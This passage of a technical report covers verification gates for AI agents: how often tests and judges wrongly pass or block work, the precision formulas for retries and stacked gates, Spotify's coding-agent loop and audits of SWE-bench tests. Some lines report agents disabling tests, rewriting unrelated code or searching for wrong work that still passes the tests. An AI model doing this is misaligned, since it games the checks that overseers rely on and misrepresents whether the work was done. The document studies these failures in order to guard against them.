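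### The pilot behind the design

The pilot compared five versions of one agent in 47 runs, all on a model with 8 billion parameters. Two versions had no verification and answered none of ten questions. With a limit of 12 steps, they used all 12 every time without submitting an answer. Without the limit, they called the same tool repeatedly until the provider cut them off. The version with gates but no planner answered eight questions correctly and abstained on two.

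Gates also produced eight of the nine corrections. A correction means the controller rejected work and then accepted a different answer on the retry. The gates rejected work 24 times in all, while the judges rejected intermediate results three times and produced the ninth correction.

The sample is very small. The "ten questions" were five questions asked twice, and the gated version's second pass exactly reproduced its first because the model ran without randomness, so the main result is four questions out of five. The gated version also had guards, including one against repeated actions that could have stopped the endless tool calls without any gate.

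Planning made the verified agents worse. One of the 12 runs that carried out a plan produced a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. Splitting 12 steps among four subtasks left three for each, just enough to search, read and finish, so the agent had no spare steps to recover from a bad search. A judge meant to catch bad plans rejected all five it saw, usually because the plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so no revision could have passed.

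A few informal runs suggest that the results would differ with larger models. Those models did finish without verification, but on harder questions they sometimes settled on a plausible but wrong person and answered fluently. The gates passed these answers, and the judge rejected some of them.

### Hard and advisory findings in the in-car assistant

Bouchekir and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale in their in-car assistant. A model drafts each turn (a spoken reply, some tool calls, or both), and 25 gates check the draft before the driver hears it or the car acts on it. Besides the checks described earlier, one gate holds back an action until the assistant has read the data that the policy depends on. Another covers questions about the future. If the driver asks whether a charging station will be open on arrival at 20:00, the assistant has to consult the opening hours, because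 a filter for stations that are open now doesn't show whether they will be open then.

Each gate can produce hard and advisory findings. A hard finding always sends the draft back. An advisory finding goes first to a second model call, the critic, which can confirm or discard it. The critic cannot overturn a hard finding or add one of its own, so its mistakes can let through a draft with advisory findings but not one with a hard finding.

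With this many gates, two can conflict. One may require a call that another flags once the assistant has added it, and the draft would alternate between the two versions until the budget ran out. The controller therefore drops any finding that requires a set of actions the assistant has already revised away. For the rest of that turn, it also relaxes the gate that requires more data. This prevents a deadlock, but it may drop the correct finding.

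The number of revisions is limited. If the draft still has hard findings when the limit is reached, the assistant revises it once more, optionally with a stronger model. The published algorithm then releases the draft without checking it again, whereas Afoud and Wu would abstain.

The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the competition. At least one of its three attempts succeeded on 80.0% of the 30 hidden tasks, against 66.7% for the organizers' baseline. All three attempts succeeded on 53.3%, against 50.0%, a difference of one task. The ranking used this stricter measure, and the assistant tied for ninth to eleventh place among 21 entries. On eight tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed. The model writes a different draft each time, and the gates have nothing to check where no rule covers the task. Each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, which is a long time for a driver to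 wait.

### When the check itself breaks

If a gate in the car crashes, the controller carries on as if the gate had found nothing. Letting work through when a check breaks is called failing open. Bouchekir and colleagues chose this so that a defective gate could never block a good draft. A controller that fails closed stops when a check breaks.

Developers often build systems that fail open, perhaps without meaning to. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. It compared the code at each place with rules the code ought to enforce, which a model had derived and people had reviewed. In 30 of the 40 systems, some code replaced an invalid reply with a default or passed a failure on as a normal result. Such code accounted for 57 of the 130 cases in which a program contradicted the rule it should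 have enforced.

Whether a gate should fail open or fail closed depends on how often the work is wrong and how much damage a bad result could do. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well models write verifiers, includes one written by Kimi K3 that ran out of time on six of 15 pieces of work. Failing open would have accepted the five that were wrong, while failing closed would have rejected the one that was correct. If most of the work had been correct, failing open would have made fewer mistakes. A gate in front of a payment or a deletion should fail closed because of the damage a bad result could do.

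A broken check can also look like a working one. Another verifier in the same benchmark, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, expected structured data but received a plain user name. It returned "fail" on all nine correct pieces of work before reading the order it was supposed to check. A controller can't choose between failing open and closed here, because nothing signals that the check broke. The verifier should have returned an indeterminate verdict when it could not read its input.

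### Setting authority separately for a pass and a block

A verifier's passes and blocks can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can only propose that a task is complete, and a separate verifier decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier has read-only access because if it could repair the work, the log would no longer separate checking from fixing. The system fails closed, meaning it withholds completion if the verifier never ran, if evidence is missing or out of date, or if no one clearly owns the task.

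Nguyen and Tran also ran a second, rule-based verifier in the background that recorded verdicts but could not act on them. It marked 1,526 claims as safe, and none turned out to be wrong. It flagged another 518 as risky, but only two of those flags were right. If its blocks had been binding, it would have held up hundreds of tasks unnecessarily, and people would soon have learned to ignore it.

Giving both verdicts the same authority would mean either ignoring the verifier's useful passes or enforcing its mistaken blocks. The controller could instead count a pass towards acceptance and run another lightweight check after a block. But a developer would need stronger evidence before giving even the passes authority. The data contained only two claims that deserved a block, so a verifier that passed everything would have made just two mistakes. Nguyen and Tran treated both of the second verifier's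 verdicts as advisory.

The case study can't show whether the main gate improved the work, because it didn't compare results with and without the gate. Only 17 of the 1,801 recorded verifications came from production tasks. The gate admitted nine of those and blocked eight.

### Spotify's production loop

In December 2025, Spotify described a loop of this kind that it ran across thousands of software components. The company had long used scripts for routine maintenance. According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, its automated system has merged more than 2.5 million pull requests, most without a person involved. Scripts struggle with complicated changes, so Spotify gave those to a coding agent. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) explains that the agent replaced only the script that makes the change, while the existing system still chose the repositories and opened and merged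 the pull requests.

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* ranks three ways the agent can fail. Producing no pull request is a minor annoyance. A pull request that fails its automated tests takes up an engineer's time. The most serious failure is a change that passes the tests and is still wrong, because reviewers can easily miss it among thousands of others.

The loop starts with deterministic verifiers, which Spotify's software selects based on the repository's contents. For example, a pom.xml file activates the verifier for Maven, a tool that builds Java programs. The agent is given only a general "verify" tool and needs no information about how each build system works. Many verifiers return only the relevant error messages when a check fails and a very short message when it passes, which saves space in the agent's context. The agent can call the tool at any time, but the controller also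 runs every relevant verifier before it opens a pull request. If one fails, the controller shows the user an error instead of opening the pull request.

A judge runs last. It receives the original instructions and the proposed change, and mainly catches agents that do more than they were asked, such as rewriting unrelated code or disabling an unreliable test. A test runner cannot catch a disabled test, because that test no longer fails. Across thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter. The agent corrected its work in half of those, leaving roughly one session in eight with an unresolved veto.

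The judge's vetoes were binding, although Spotify had not yet measured how often the judge was right. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) covers a talk in which two Spotify engineers reported 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days. It also reports that by March 2026 the team had found the judge too rigid, because it blocked valid changes, and had moved to prompt-based verification as the models improved.

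## How much a pass is worth when the check can err

A developer who has labelled some of an agent's past work as correct or wrong can calculate how much to trust a verifier's verdict. The calculation uses three numbers: how often the agent is right, how often the verifier passes correct work (the true accept rate, τ), and how often it passes wrong work (the false accept rate, f).

### The precision of a pass

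Let p be the probability that a piece of work is correct before anything checks it. A piece of work is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. Wrong work makes up the remaining 1 − p and passes at the rate f, so the overall probability of a pass is s = τp + f(1 − p). Dividing a by s gives the precision of a pass, the probability that work is correct once it has passed:

precision = a/s = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

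Suppose a test suite passes 95% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 patches from an agent that is right 60% of the time and 1,000 from an agent that is right 20% of the time.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 600 | 200 |
| Correct patches that pass | 570 | 190 |
| Wrong patches that pass | 40 | 80 |
| Precision of a pass | 570/610, about 0.93 | 190/270, about 0.70 |

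The test suite is the same in both columns, but a pass is wrong about 7% of the time in one and 30% of the time in the other. A developer who measured precision on easy tasks and then gave the agent hard ones would trust the gate too much.

Rejections follow the opposite pattern and are less reliable for the better agent. The suite rejects 390 patches from the better agent, and 30 of these (one in 13) are correct. It rejects 730 from the weaker agent, and only ten (one in 73) are correct. If a controller can run only one extra check, it should use it on passes when the agent is usually wrong, and has more reason to use it on rejections when the agent is usually right.

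The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, because a pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by τ/f. In this example τ/f is 9.5, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9.5 to 4, which is again a probability of 0.70. Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) uses this rule as the basis for a theory of how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. If f is zero, as it is for a sound proof checker, all work that passes is correct, however weak the agent. If f equals τ, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

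Reducing false accepts usually improves precision far more than reducing false rejects. For the agent that is right 20% of the time, raising τ from 0.95 to 1 increases precision from 0.70 to 0.71, while halving f from 0.10 to 0.05 increases it to 0.83. To reach a precision of 0.95, the suite could pass at most 7.5% of the better agent's wrong patches and 1.25% of the weaker agent's.

The requirement becomes much stricter when correct work is very rare. In one experiment by Brown and colleagues, a small model solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt each, and 7.1% with 10,000. At a success rate of 0.02%, a test suite that passed one wrong program in 1,000 would accept about five wrong programs for every correct one. Searching through thousands of poor attempts therefore makes sense with a proof checker, but rarely with ordinary tests.

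### What more attempts add

After a rejection, the controller can ask for a fresh attempt and return the first one that passes. For the controller to return correct work on attempt k, the first k − 1 attempts must all fail the check, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1), and the next must be correct and pass, which has probability a. Adding this up over N attempts gives a geometric series:

success = a + (1 − s)a + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)a = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

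*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a controller that makes all N attempts and picks at random among those that pass. The formula is part of SPLIT, a method that uses a small labelled sample to decide how to divide a computing budget between models, attempts and checks.

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that at least one of N attempts passes, and a/s is the precision of a pass. Only the first depends on N. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the probability of success approaches a/s and can never exceed it.

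The next table applies the formula to the weaker agent (p = 0.2, τ = 0.95, f = 0.10). Coverage is the probability that at least one attempt is correct, whether or not the verifier finds it.

| Attempts | Coverage | Returns correct work | Returns wrong work | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 19.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 32.9% | 13.8% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 55.8% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
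| 10 | 89.3% | 67.3% | 28.4% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 70.2% | 29.6% | 0.2% |

Five attempts include at least one correct patch 67% of the time, but the controller returns a correct patch only 56% of the time. About two points of this gap come from the check rejecting correct patches. The other nine come from wrong patches that passed before a correct one did.

More attempts cannot raise the ceiling because they don't make a passing patch more likely to be correct. An extra attempt can only turn an abstention into an answer, and that answer is correct 70% of the time, like any other pass. Going from one attempt to 20 nearly eliminates abstentions but raises the share of tasks with a wrong result from 8% to almost 30%. The number of solved tasks also rises steadily, so a developer who tracks only that number would miss the increase in wrong results.

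A controller that retries until an attempt passes needs 1/s attempts on average, as Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. That is 3.7 attempts for the weaker agent and 1.6 for the better one. A more lenient gate reduces the number of attempts by letting more wrong work through, so a low retry rate may reflect either a good agent or a bad check. The paper treats the problem as turning one probability distribution into another, and its results level off at the same ceiling.

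Once an attempt passes, more attempts at the same task are wasted unless the controller has some way to choose between passes. In Iyengar's simulations, controllers that stopped each programming task at its first pass solved about as many tasks as controllers that used the whole budget, while using 5–25% less of it.

If a verifier gives a score, the controller can instead return the attempt with the highest score. The ceiling is then the verifier's precision at the top of its scale, which may be higher or lower than its average precision above a pass mark. With 16 attempts at each of several real software issues, choosing the patch that a model scored highest solved 4.4 percentage points more issues than using the best of three fixed pass marks. The controller can't do this with a test suite that returns only pass or fail, so the developer has to improve the tests, use a better agent, or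 give the agent easier work.

### Why a late pass deserves less trust

The formula treats every task as equally difficult, which is rarely true. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

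When tasks vary in difficulty, the formula has to be applied to each level of difficulty and the results averaged. Easy tasks tend to pass early and drop out, so retries go mostly to hard tasks, where p is low and a pass is less likely to be right.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this for programs written by language models. The study used two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and treated the tests that came with each benchmark as the verifier. It used much larger test suites for the same tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to determine whether a program was correct, so a program that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones was a false accept. One such program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this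 error because they contained no decimals.

The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of the earlier ones. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a model that has two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In this model, Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

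With these values, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct about 84% of the time. A failed first attempt raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, so a pass on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. After two failures, the task is almost certainly hard, and a pass on the third attempt is correct only 42% of the time, even though the tests are the same.

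*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Experts rechecked answers that a verifier had passed, with the problems grouped by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing answer. They judged 28% of passing answers wrong when this took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Language models that rechecked the answers missed many of these errors. One judged 11.8%, 18.4% and 24.4% of the answers wrong in the three groups, and another judged even fewer wrong. A developer who used either model to estimate f would have thought the verifier much better than it was.

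A controller should therefore record how many attempts each piece of work needed. It could accept a pass on the first attempt but require a further check for a pass on the fifth, even though the tests were the same.

The verifier's error rates also vary between tasks. Iyengar ran tens of thousands of programs against the public example tests of competition problems. For most problems the false accept rate was zero, but for a few it was high. On real software issues, a model that judged patches was more lenient when the issue was easy. A forecast that let the error rates differ between issues was off by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 5.4 for one that used a single average for all issues.

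These calculations also assume that the attempts on a task are independent, but a retry with feedback depends on the attempt before it. An error message may help the agent fix the fault, which raises p, or help it pass the test without fixing anything, which raises f. For the second case, Aksu replaces f with the highest false accept rate the agent could reach by searching for wrong work that passes. If that search raised f from 0.10 to 0.50 for the agent that is right 20% of the time, precision would fall from 0.70 to 0.32. Tests that the agent cannot see reduce this risk, though it can still use repeated verdicts to guide its search.

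### How many attempts are worth making

Whether a precision of 0.70 is good enough depends on what a wrong result costs. Suppose a correct result has a benefit B, a wrong result that passes has a cost C, and an abstention is worth nothing. An attempt produces accepted correct work with probability a and accepted wrong work with probability s − a, so it is worth making if aB is greater than (s − a)C. Rearranging gives a threshold for the precision of a pass:

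a/s > C / (B + C)

If the harm from a wrong result equals the benefit from a correct one, precision must exceed 50%. If the harm is four times the benefit, precision must exceed 80%, and if it is ten times the benefit, 91%. These thresholds leave out the cost of computing, which can only reduce the number of worthwhile attempts.

For the two kinds of task described above, the controller should make two attempts if the harm from accepting a wrong answer equals the benefit of accepting a correct one, since a pass on the third attempt would be right only 42% of the time. It should make one attempt if the harm is double the benefit, and none if the harm is ten times the benefit, because even a pass on the first attempt isn't reliable enough.

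Stroebl and colleagues also tested this on real programs. They drew 200 programs per task from each model and gave a reward of 1 for accepting a correct program and a penalty of 0 to 8 for accepting a wrong one. They calculated the average reward for every limit from one attempt to 200, reshuffling the programs 1,000 times. When the penalty was four times the reward, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, which were from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At high enough penalties, the best number of attempts was zero.

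Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the results differed between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong passes rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama models it rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when wrong passes did little harm. A retry limit copied from another system may therefore be too high or too low, and a developer has to work out the limit from the agent's own record.

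### When there is only one attempt

With N = 1, the success formula reduces to τp. This cannot be higher than p, so a gate on a single attempt never increases the number of correct results. It can remove wrong results, but it also loses some correct ones.

Iyengar found a large loss of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that OpenAI screened for faulty tasks. A coding agent with 32 billion parameters produced 22 patches for each of 492 issues. A second model read each patch without running it and estimated the probability that it was correct. With one attempt per issue, accepting every patch resolved 32.5% of issues, while accepting only patches that scored at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%. The filter passed only about 77% of the correct patches, and the controller had no second attempt to replace rejected ones.

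SPLIT used no filter for a single attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. With more attempts, rejecting a correct patch matters less because another correct one may follow, but a wrong patch that passes can still end the search.

However, the filter may still be useful despite the drop from 32.5% to 25.1%. The comparison counts both abstentions and wrong patches as failures, so it doesn't measure the benefit of stopping wrong patches. For the test suite and the better agent in the first table, a gate on a single attempt loses 30 correct patches out of 1,000 and stops 360 wrong ones, which most teams would accept. If wrong patches are easy to discard, or a person will review each patch anyway, the controller can attach the verdict as advice and let the patch through.

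### Stronger models and the mistakes that pass

A better model raises p, so its passes should be more trustworthy. Stroebl and colleagues found that, on both benchmarks, programs that had passed the original tests failed the extended ones more often if they came from weaker models. Most of the difference came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct.

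This limits what retries can do for a weak model. If a strong model is correct on 85% of its first attempts, and only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, the weak model cannot catch up however many attempts it makes. Several of the weaker models were in this position relative to a single attempt by GPT-4o. Many cheap attempts can replace one by a better model only if the verifier is accurate enough, which tempers the hope that experiments like those of Brown and colleagues had encouraged.

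Iyengar's later analysis seems to point the other way. It used the HumanEval programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, and again treated the extended tests as the truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Ranking all 17 models by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by false accept rate, so stronger models' mistakes were more likely to pass.

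Both findings are correct, because the percentages have different denominators. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed, which is f. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which is one minus the precision. A model can do worse on one measure and better on the other, although Iyengar presents the result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues.

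The next table shows how, using Iyengar's two false accept rates and assumed accuracies of 10% for the weaker model and 90% for the stronger one. Each model writes 2,000 programs, and every correct program passes the check.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 200 | 1,800 |
| Wrong programs | 1,800 | 200 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 27 (1.5% of wrong programs) | 62 (31% of wrong programs) |
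| All programs that pass | 227 | 1,862 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The stronger model's mistakes are about 20 times as likely to pass the check as the weaker model's, but it makes so few mistakes that its passing outputs are still more likely to be correct.

The false accept rate is probably higher for strong models because they fail mainly on unusual cases, while weak models often write code that fails on ordinary inputs, which any test would catch. The pattern also appears outside software tests. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. When a stronger model wrote the answers, the checking models caught fewer of its errors and were only slightly better at recognizing its correct answers.

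If a verifier gives scores, a developer can correct much of this by setting a separate pass mark for each model. A test suite has no pass mark, so it can't be corrected this way. Iyengar compared two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 19 reward models. At a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's on 16 of the 19. When the pass mark was set separately for each model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened on only nine. The fixed mark had produced a bigger gap because the reward models gave the larger model higher scores overall.

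If a team upgrades its agent but keeps the same tests, a pass could become less trustworthy on hard tasks. Suppose a new model raises p on those tasks from 0.2 to 0.3, but its mistakes are subtler and raise f from 0.10 to 0.30. With τ still at 0.95, the precision of a pass falls from 0.70 to 0.58, even though the agent is better. These numbers are hypothetical, and the 17 models and the short HumanEval tasks are old, so the rates for current agents may be very different. A developer can learn the new f only by measuring it on the new model's own mistakes.

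### What several gates add

If one gate is not reliable enough, a controller can require work to pass several. When the gates err independently, each pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by that gate's τ/f. For the agent that is right 20% of the time, a second independent gate with the same error rates raises the precision of a pass from 0.70 to 0.96, but lowers the share of correct work that gets through from 95% to about 90%.

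A second gate adds much less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Running the same deterministic test suite twice leaves precision at 0.70, because everything that passed the first time passes again. If half of the wrong work that passes the first gate also passes the second, precision rises to about 0.82. Two gates can make the same mistakes because they test the same condition, or because the same model wrote both and misread the request both times.

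*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models gates whose errors are neither fully independent nor completely overlapping. Each wrong answer has its own probability of passing a gate. An obvious mistake might pass 5% of the time and a subtle one 95%. The first gate removes most of the obvious mistakes, so subtle ones make up a larger share of the errors that reach the second gate, and a larger share still at the third. Each additional gate therefore removes a smaller share of the errors that reach it.

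The table gives precision, the share of answers passing every gate that are correct, assuming that half of all answers are correct and each gate passes 30% of wrong answers on average. In the columns with shared mistakes, the correlation between two gates' verdicts on a wrong answer is 0.3. The last column adds false rejects, so each gate passes 67% of correct answers on average, and some correct answers are much more likely to pass than others.

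| Gates | Independent, no false rejects | Shared mistakes, no false rejects | Shared mistakes and false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% | 75.1% |

A developer who measured one gate and assumed that five gates would fail independently would expect about one wrong result in 400, but the actual rate would be about one in 21.

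If gates never reject correct work, adding more of them still helps, but only up to a limit when some mistakes pass every gate. If 10% of wrong answers always pass and half of all answers are correct, precision can't exceed 91%, however many gates are added. For an agent that is right 20% of the time, the limit is 71%. A single gate with f = 0.10 that passed all correct work would reach the same precision, so a stack of gates can't do better than that one gate.

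When gates sometimes reject correct answers, adding more gates can lower precision. In the last column, precision peaks at five gates and falls to 62.3% with 20, which is lower than with one. In this example, fewer correct answers than wrong ones are accepted by nearly every gate, so a growing stack eventually removes correct answers faster than wrong ones. A developer who looked only at average pass rates would miss this, because each gate alone is more than twice as likely to pass a correct answer as a wrong one.

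Han's figures come from a mathematical model and simulated data, so they do not establish how much the misses of real gates overlap. Chenglin Yang (2026) found in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that, on a large set of labelled agent actions, a rule-based gate and a model judge missed dangerous actions almost independently, while two judges shared many of their misses. This supports Han's advice to add a different kind of check, such as a database query alongside a test suite, before adding another of the same kind.

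Han also proposes a way to measure the overlap for a verifier whose verdict can vary from run to run. The developer collects wrong answers from the agent being checked and runs the verifier at least twice on each one. Two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate the correlation, but finding mistakes that pass every time takes many more. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer could barely distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but 50 were enough. Repeating a deterministic check always gives the same verdict, so for deterministic gates the developer can instead run all the gates on the agent's known mistakes and measure what fraction pass every one. This gives the false accept rate of the whole stack without assuming that the gates err independently.

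## How often software tests accept bad work and reject good work

The formulas need values for τ and f. Public benchmarks of software tasks use tests as a gate, much as a controller does, and outsiders can check how often those tests err by examining the tasks, tests and patches. Audits in 2026 found that the tests frequently accepted bad work and rejected good work.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

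When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and only 500 made the final set, so its tests should have been good. By early 2026, the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, which made many correct solutions fail.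 In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI selected tasks that a model had often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for failing. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, therefore treats the audit as evidence of how tests go wrong, not of how often. If the engineers were right, about 82 of the audited tasks were faulty. That is 16% of the benchmark, but 362 tasks were not audited.

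A flawed test can also pass a model for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that introduced it. The release notes were probably in the model's training data.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July, describes a second audit that led the company to withdraw that recommendation.

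An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents inspected each repository, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision after several independent passes. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers judged each task before seeing the automated analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI named no replacement.

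OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds.

| Fault | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions | False reject |
| Underspecified prompt | The description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three | False reject |
| Low-coverage tests | Users should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supply one | False accept |
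| Misleading prompt | The description asks for one space, but the test expects two | False reject |

The engineers found low-coverage tests in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on models' failures, which lenient tests don't cause.

The registration example comes from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. The audit used Claude to help examine 100 random tasks and found many tests that barely checked the requested behavior. One test checked whether the number 3 was absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and wrongly required the answer "false".

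In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Many repairs only changed which tests the grader ran, so not all of these tasks were broken in OpenAI's sense. The largest group, 247 tasks, had problems in the grading setup. For example, one container lacked a program that a test needed, so the test runner skipped the test and the verifier counted it as a failure. In another 141 tasks, the tests required something the instructions did not state.

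Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so the revised tests could have rejected correct work by this agent on at most four tasks. The score does not limit how many wrong patches might have passed.

### Error rates for tasks and for patches

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited almost all of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, rather than only the tasks that models failed. Two language models read every condition that the tests imposed on a fix. When either model suspected that a condition was unfair, coding agents wrote a different fix that followed the task description and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected a fix that at least one of the two models still considered reasonable. This happened in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%.

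They also examined 1,854 patches that a small model had written and that passed the tests. A patch counted as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong, and another 37.3% were undetermined. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong without seeing the verdicts. One agreed with the verdict on 10 and the other on 12. Some of the 26.1% may therefore be correct, but the rule also misses patches that fix only part of the issue.

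A developer can't put either percentage straight into the formulas as an error rate. The 55% is a share of tasks, and a task counts as faulty even if its tests reject only one unusual fix, so it doesn't mean that τ is 0.45. The 26.1% is a share of passing patches, so it is one minus the precision of a pass, not f.

One estimate comes closer to measuring τ and f. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve had a model judge patches for 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The benchmark's tests accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. If these are shares of all wrong and all correct patches, f is about 0.085 and τ is about 0.76. Datacurve has an interest in the result because it makes a rival benchmark, and its judge can also err.

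The share of passing work that is wrong varies greatly between settings. Wu and colleagues recount an audit of 877 patches from three systems that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Running all the tests that the projects' developers had written showed that 68 of the patches (8%) were wrong. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), only four of 216 passing bug fixes for short programming problems failed a fuller set of tests. A likely reason is that the model started from a nearly correct program and usually changed little of it.

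The agent can't see the tests in these benchmarks, which probably makes false rejects more common than in ordinary work. An agent in a company's repository can usually read the existing tests and see which function names they require, but it can also write code just to pass them.

Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the tasks the small model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. On one task, adding a missing sentence to the description raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight. Repeated failure is therefore evidence of a problem with the gate as well as the agent. If a controller responds by calling a stronger model, the task may cost more and still end with another correct patch that the same test rejects.

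### What maintainers would merge

A patch can pass every test and still be unfit to merge. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. They treated the patches much like ordinary pull requests, and nobody told them which ones came from AI.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. The researchers used this rate as a baseline, so an agent whose patches were accepted 34% of the time received an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' adjusted merge rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated grade, compared with about 35 points below without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' passing patches.

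Only some of the rejected patches were false accepts, which didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others were rejected only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. The 68% also shows that experienced maintainers disagree about what is ready to merge. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being ready, so many of the disagreements were over small remaining changes.

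The researchers do not claim that agents can't produce mergeable work. The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, as a human developer normally would, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the usual automated checks, on old issues from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The researchers still consider benchmarks useful for comparing models, but warn against assuming that an agent that scores 60% can resolve 60% of real issues.

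In a small side check, the maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may reflect different methods. OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed and counted any task whose tests could reject correct work, while the side check looked at particular patches. The side check's sample was also small and not random.

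### When the agent gets the blame

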